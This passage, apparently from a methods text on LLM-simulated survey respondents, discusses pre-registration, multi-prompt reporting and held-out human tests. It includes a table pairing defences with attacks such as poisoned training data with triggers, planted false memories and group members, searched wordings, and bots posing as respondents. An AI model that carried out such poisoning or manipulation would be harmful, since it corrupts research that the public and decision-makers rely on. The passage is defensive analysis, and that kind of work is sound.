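Registration protects simulated studies less than studies of people. Secretly running a human experiment first to see which version works takes time and money, but a researcher can run 200 simulated versions overnight and register the best one. A public registration also gives outside attackers the exact prompt to practise on, so it may be better to keep the plan sealed until the study ends.

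Reporting results from many prompt versions makes it harder to select a prompt for the result it gives. A researcher could list acceptable wordings, answer orders and formats, draw 40 combinations at random, and publish all 40 results. If support for a new bus route ranges from 0.46 to 0.63 across them, a headline claiming majority support isn't justified, even if the registered prompt gave 0.58.

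An attacker can still search for a wording that gives a result well outside this range. The versions can also all be wrong in the same way, for example because they share a poisoned model, a false memory or a leading statement. Trying several models helps only if their errors differ, and in the ChangeMyView study the models agreed with one another more than with people.

A held-out human test compares the simulation with people whose answers played no part in building or tuning it. Hullman and colleagues describe a design by Manning and Horton that starts with a complete list of scenarios, such as every combination of the number of players and the sum of money in a game. The researchers draw scenarios at random, use some to choose the best prompt, and measure its accuracy on the others. The measured accuracy is valid for the whole list even if the model memorised some scenarios in training,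 but it can't be assumed to hold for scenarios that aren't on the list.

A held-out test usually won't include an attacker's messages, and ordinary messages may not reveal the weakness, as the naive persuader in PersuasionTrace showed. The test should therefore also include messages optimised against the simulated person. Even then, it covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

Tests of simulated people also need reference data from real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes what could happen if someone republished simulated answers as human survey data and later models learned from them. The reference data would then contain the models' own errors, so comparing models with it would no longer reveal those errors. Keeping human datasets from before chatbots could complete surveys would preserve a clean comparison for questions whose answers change slowly.

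### Matching the measures to the attacks

| Attack | What helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered options or altered wording | Results from many prompt versions | A wording found by search |
| A researcher choosing the settings that give the wanted result | Registration and held-out people | Trial runs before registration |
| Repetition or hostile conversation | A belief layer that discounts duplicates | Messages that the appraiser overrates |
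| False profile or memory | A log of belief changes, or the statistical correction if both runs contain the false entry | False entries in one run only |
| Planted member of a group | A belief layer with stubbornness fitted to people | Wrong settings, and a biased appraiser |
| Poisoned training data | The statistical correction | Triggers in one run only, and errors within groups |
| Automated survey respondents | Recruiting and checking participants more carefully | Respondents that pass the checks, whose answers the correction imports |

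The statistical correction is harder to use against a planted group member than it looks from the formula. People in a discussion influence one another, so ten people in one group don't provide ten independent answers. To correct a simulated focus group, a researcher would need a matched sample of real focus groups, and 300 people in groups of ten would count as only 30 observations. Many companies would find it simpler to run only the real groups.

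The correction also changes only the final estimate, not the simulated people's individual answers. A pharmacy could therefore publish an accurate estimate of how many patients would take a tablet while its staff practised on simulated patients who were far too easy to persuade. A program that learns to persuade by practising on those patients would have the same problem, because it learns from their individual replies.
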